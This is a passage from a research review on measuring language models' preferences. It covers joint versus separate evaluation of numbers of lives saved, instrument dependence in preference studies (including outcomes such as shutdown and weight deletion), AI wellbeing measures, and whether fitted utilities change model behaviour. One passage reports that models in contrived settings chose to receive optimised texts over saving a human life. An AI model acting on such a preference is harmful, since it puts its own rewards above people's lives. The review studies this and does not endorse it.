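Comparison can also draw attention to considerations other than number. *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (Sunstein, 2018) discusses many such cases, and Conversable Economist's post of the same title (2018) recounts one. One cause would improve the detection of skin cancer in farm workers, and the other would protect dolphin breeding grounds. People who considered each cause alone expected more satisfaction from giving to the dolphins and would pay about the same for either. When people considered both together, they expected much more satisfaction from helping the farm workers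 and would pay far more to help them. Many people would call the joint judgment the more considered one.

Researchers could test whether a model endorses its joint ratings by showing it both sets of ratings and asking whether it would revise one of them. Models often revise an answer just because someone asks, so half the prompts should ask about the separate ratings and half about the joint ones. If the model revises its separate ratings much more readily than its joint ones, that would be some evidence that it endorses the joint ones.

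### When comparison exaggerates

Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue in *Distinction Bias* that comparison can mislead. People usually choose between options side by side but then live with only one. A buyer might pay for slightly better speakers after hearing two pairs in a shop and never notice the difference at home.

In their first experiment, 249 students imagined trying to sell a book of their own poems. On a scale from 1 to 9, some rated how happy they would be in each of four scenarios, while others saw and rated only one.

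| Copies sold | Judged alone | Judged with the other three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.18 | 1.66 |
| 80 | 7.14 | 3.34 |
| 160 | 7.57 | 6.26 |
| 240 | 7.86 | 8.54 |

Tripling sales from 80 to 240 copies added 0.7 points for students who saw one scenario and 5.2 points for those who saw all four. But the difference between selling nothing and selling 80 copies was larger for students who saw one scenario. When Hsee and Zhang replaced sales with a professor's grade for the book, the two groups gave almost the same ratings, because students know what a B means without seeing an A.

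The poem study's results may partly reflect how people use a scale, since anyone rating four scenarios together has a reason to spread the ratings out. Another experiment, with 243 students in China, avoids this problem by using choices and real experiences. Students could recall a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate, or recall a success while eating a 5-gram one. About 65% of those given the choice took the failure and the larger chocolate. But among students who received one option without knowing about the other, those who recalled a success were much happier (2.41 against −0.71 on a scale from −4 to 4).

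Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments with 824 people online. They replicated the poem result. In the other experiment, on how people feel after working through 10 or 25 positive or negative words, comparison did not consistently lead people to overestimate the difference. Anvari and colleagues call the overall support mixed. The failure matters because the poem study was entirely hypothetical, whereas Hsee and Zhang's claim is about what people actually experience. Anvari and colleagues didn't repeat the chocolate study, which tests that claim more directly.

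Even if the claim is right, it gives little reason to trust separate ratings of lives, because the value of a rescue doesn't depend mainly on how it feels to the person or model rating it. Saving 10,000 people instead of 100 matters to the other 9,900 whether or not anyone compares the two numbers. Hsee and Zhang allow for such cases. They advise matching the way people choose to the way they will experience the result, but say an admissions officer looking for the students with the most academic potential should compare applicants, because the goal isn't anyone's enjoyment.

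Their argument applies better to Marks and Vollberg's ratings of how winning money would feel, because winners rarely have a second win to compare with the first.

### What the comparison leaves out

Sunstein concludes that neither mode is reliable. In separate evaluation, people may neglect something important because they can't judge it. In joint evaluation, they may give too much weight to whatever differs most visibly between the options. He thinks joint evaluation is often better in law and policy, and that an even broader view of the options would be better still, if feasible.

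Research on public policy illustrates the second risk. In *Are 'nudges' getting a fair shot?*, Davidai and Shafir (2018) compared attitudes to traditional measures, such as information campaigns, with attitudes to "nudges", which change behaviour without much deliberation. People strongly preferred the traditional measures when they saw both, but much less so when they judged each alone. When people were also told how effective the policies were, they were willing to endorse nudges even in joint evaluation. So the original comparison had made the difference in how the policies work obvious but left out their effectiveness, which people also cared about.

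Joint evaluation could make the number of lives count for too much. This risk is small if the outcomes differ only in that number, because the number should then decide between them. It grows when the outcomes also differ in certainty or in who benefits, for example if a prompt gives precise numbers of lives but describes the risks vaguely. Joint ratings also depend on which numbers appear together, so joint evaluation is better evidence of which outcome a model prefers than of how much it prefers it.

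### One case at a time

The best argument for separate evaluation is that it can match how a model is used in practice. A model that screens requests for emergency flights may receive one request per prompt. If it barely distinguishes a request that would save 100 people from one that would save 10,000, the agency using it needs to know, even if the model would rank the two correctly side by side.

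A plane sent to one flood can't go to another, so an economist might reply that every decision is a choice among several options. That is a good reason for the agency to show the model several requests at once, but it doesn't make the model consider alternatives the agency hasn't mentioned.

Separate ratings won't necessarily predict separate decisions either, because the agency needs a yes or no, which is a different response format from a rating. With money, gpt-5-nano's flat ratings didn't explain its choices between gambles. To predict how a model will treat requests, the agency should test it on realistic requests, using the format and instructions it will have in the job.

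In some jobs the model does choose between options. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models chose between tasks and then performed them. The models had consistent preferences, for example for explaining concepts over giving relationship advice, and more capable models had stronger and more coherent ones. Here the forced choice is the behaviour we want to predict, so joint evaluation is the natural way to predict it. But choosing which task to do is very different from deciding how many lives justify a flight.

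### Is value proportional to the number of lives?

To call the steeper curve more accurate, we would already have to know how steep it should be. The usual argument for valuing lives in proportion to their number is that each person has as much to lose no matter how many others are saved, so each rescue should add the same amount of value.

The claim that value should rise in proportion to the number of lives is a moral one, and people can reject it without making a mistake in arithmetic. Someone might agree that every person matters equally but deny that separate people's losses add up to a single total. Someone else might think it is worse for a disaster to wipe out a whole community than to kill the same number of people far apart, which could make value rise faster than the number of lives. A government may have good reasons to adopt proportional value as a rule for spending public money,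 but those reasons don't come from measurements of a model.

Almost everyone accepts the weaker claim that saving more people is better if everything else is equal, and a model with an exponent of 0.1 satisfies it. Valuations that change just because another rescue appears in the prompt are harder to defend. Researchers can therefore object to a gap between joint and separate evaluation without assuming that value is proportional to the number of lives saved. To say which of the two curves is wrong, they need a view about how lives should count.

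A model's endorsement of proportional value wouldn't prove that proportional value is right. The model may have learned from human writing that every life counts equally, or dividing one number by another may be the easiest way for it to produce ratings.

### Perhaps there is no single set of values

On a third view, neither joint nor separate evaluation reveals what a model really values, because no single utility function produces both answers. Ford and colleagues reached this conclusion about models' price estimates, and one of the researchers behind *Utility Engineering* conceded that models don't have just one utility function. A model might have one valuation curve for numbers seen alone and another for numbers seen in pairs, with no truer valuation underlying them.

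*Mind the Gap* supports this view for broader values. It ranked 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, twice for each model, once from answers to direct questions about which value mattered more and once from choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When models had to pick a side in both, the correlation between the two rankings varied a lot from model to model. It rose when they could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the direct questions, from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model (1 would be a perfect match). But when they could also answer that way in the dilemmas, it fell to around zero or below for many models.

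The drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rankings used only decisive answers and many models gave few of them. Stronger evidence comes from a further test, in which the researchers put a model's own ranking of values in its instructions. The model's choices in the dilemmas didn't reliably move closer to that ranking, and Claude models' choices moved further away.

Numbers of lives are a simpler case than privacy and truthfulness, because a model can lack a settled ranking of abstract values and still always prefer saving more people. The third view is therefore much more plausible about the steepness of the curve than about its direction.

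### Do different measures agree?

If a model has stable values, different ways of asking should give similar results. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) tested this with 15 outcomes that concern the model's own welfare, such as shutdown, the loss of memory between conversations, and the freedom to leave a distressing interaction. Hung asked eight models about each outcome in five different ways, with five repeats of each.

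One instrument was a forced choice with the wording from *Utility Engineering*, and in another the model had to predict its own choice. Two were games in which the model collects points until the stated penalty becomes too high. The penalty was on a numerical scale in one game and a verbal scale in the other. In the last instrument, the model had to directly state an exchange rate between outcomes.

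Hung then split the variation in the scores into components. The key ones are D, the differences between models' rankings of the outcomes that persist across instruments, and I, the differences that change with the instrument:

instrument dependence = I / (D + I) = 0.196 / (0.028 + 0.196) ≈ 0.876

The instrument accounted for 87.6% of the variance between models' rankings. Noise could explain some of this, but in 200 simulated studies where the instrument had no effect, the figure averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%.

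The generalisability coefficient estimates how much of the variance in a model's profile across the 15 outcomes would recur with new instruments and new repeats. With n instruments and r repeats, and with E as the variance between repeats, it is

G = D / (D + I/n + E/(n × r))

E was 0.328, which gives a coefficient of 0.348 for five instruments and five repeats. With one instrument and one repeat, the coefficient would be only 0.051. Asking in different ways helps much more than asking the same question more often. Doubling the instruments from five to ten would raise the coefficient from 0.348 to 0.516, while doubling the repeats would raise it only to 0.378.

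The average ranking across all eight models also depended on the instrument. Forced choices correlated at 0.99 with models' predictions of them, and the two points games correlated with each other at 0.86. But forced choices correlated at only 0.01 with the numerical points game and −0.29 with the verbal one. The negative figure may be due to an error, because Hung had to write part of the verbal scale and can't rule out that it ran in the wrong direction.

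These results have important gaps. The 87.6% and 0.348 figures come from a balanced subset of five models, which excludes Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes (built from the same Llama base) because too many of their scores were missing. Claude refused 18% of the questions, and all of its exchange-rate answers that Hung could score were exactly zero. Hermes often exceeded the length limit. Hung also used only one setting and one version of each prompt, and never built a planned behavioural test.

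The average covers outcomes with very different coefficients. For human oversight, the coefficient was 0.894, so differences between models on that subject largely persisted when the instrument changed. For four other outcomes, including memory and the deletion of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), the coefficient was zero.

The 87.6% figure does not show how much of a model's valuation of lives comes from the question, because none of the outcomes was a number of lives and the instruments differed in format as well as mode. The figure also covers only differences between models. If every model preferred saving 10,000 people to saving 100 on every instrument, that shared preference would appear in neither D nor I, so a study of lives could still find high instrument dependence.

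The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) is more encouraging, because it found that different measures of "functional wellbeing" agreed more in larger models. Functional wellbeing means behaviour that resembles signs of good or bad experiences, whether or not models are conscious. The team, which included Mazeika, measured it in several ways, including models' choices between experiences and their own reports. The study covered 56 models, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #72*.

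Some of the evidence goes beyond correlation. The researchers trained text and images to be as attractive as possible in forced choices. The Center for AI Safety reports that these inputs also made models describe themselves as happier and respond more positively, although the training had used only choices. This isn't very surprising for text, since a description of sunlight, fresh bread and laughing friends would probably make any reply more positive. The images are more interesting because they look like noise to people, though models described them as kittens and smiling faces.

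The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hung measured whether differences between models persist when the instrument changes, while the wellbeing study measured whether one model's answers agree across measures. The experiences in the wellbeing study also ranged from creative work to violent threats, which most measures should rank in the same order. Models may find it harder to rank shutdown and memory loss consistently. Agreement can also increase with model size and still be far from complete.

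Whether agreement grows with capability may also depend on the method. In *Mind the Gap*, rankings matched more closely for more capable models when the models could stay neutral on the direct questions but not in the dilemmas (a rank correlation of 0.58 across 16 models). With the other two combinations of formats, there was no clear relationship between capability and agreement.

For numbers of lives, even perfect agreement on the order would not determine the exponent. The wellbeing study also gives a reason not to read forced choices too literally, because in contrived settings models chose to receive one of the optimised texts rather than save a human life.

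### Do fitted utilities change what a model does?

A model's answers to different questions may agree with each other without matching how it acts. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what models said they preferred with where the models went in a virtual environment, sometimes when their choice carried a penalty. They call their results "promising but nuanced".

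*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026) tested whether fitted utilities affect how well a model works. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's entry won. The researchers paired an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking with one from the bottom third. Three of the four sets of outcomes were numbers of lives saved, grouped by religion, nationality or species. Three AI judges, who didn't know which outcome the writer had seen, compared the two entries.

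| Comparison | Entries that won with the first prompt | Model–task combinations with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility or low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Urged to make an effort, or not | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| Told it is "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The middle row shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could detect it, but the prospect of a preferred outcome didn't improve the work. Entries written for harmful causes won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached, so the text about consequences did have an effect. That effect may reflect training to avoid helping with harm rather than a general tendency to work harder for better outcomes.

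This is good evidence that a high fitted utility doesn't act as an incentive in writing tasks, but weaker evidence about other behaviour. The study cites Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on performance. A model could value lives when it recommends a charity and still not write a better essay to earn a donation. It might also doubt that the sponsor exists.

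The change from joint to separate evaluation is another possible explanation. The researchers fitted the utilities to choices between two outcomes, but each writing prompt mentioned only one. A model that responds weakly to a number shown alone might treat funding to save one person and funding to save 1,000 as similar incentives. This can't fully explain the result, because offering a preferred outcome didn't improve the work even compared with offering none, and such a model should still respond to the difference between saving nobody and saving someone. Researchers could test whether separate evaluation explains part of the result by naming two prizes in each prompt, with first place saving 1,000 people and second place saving one.
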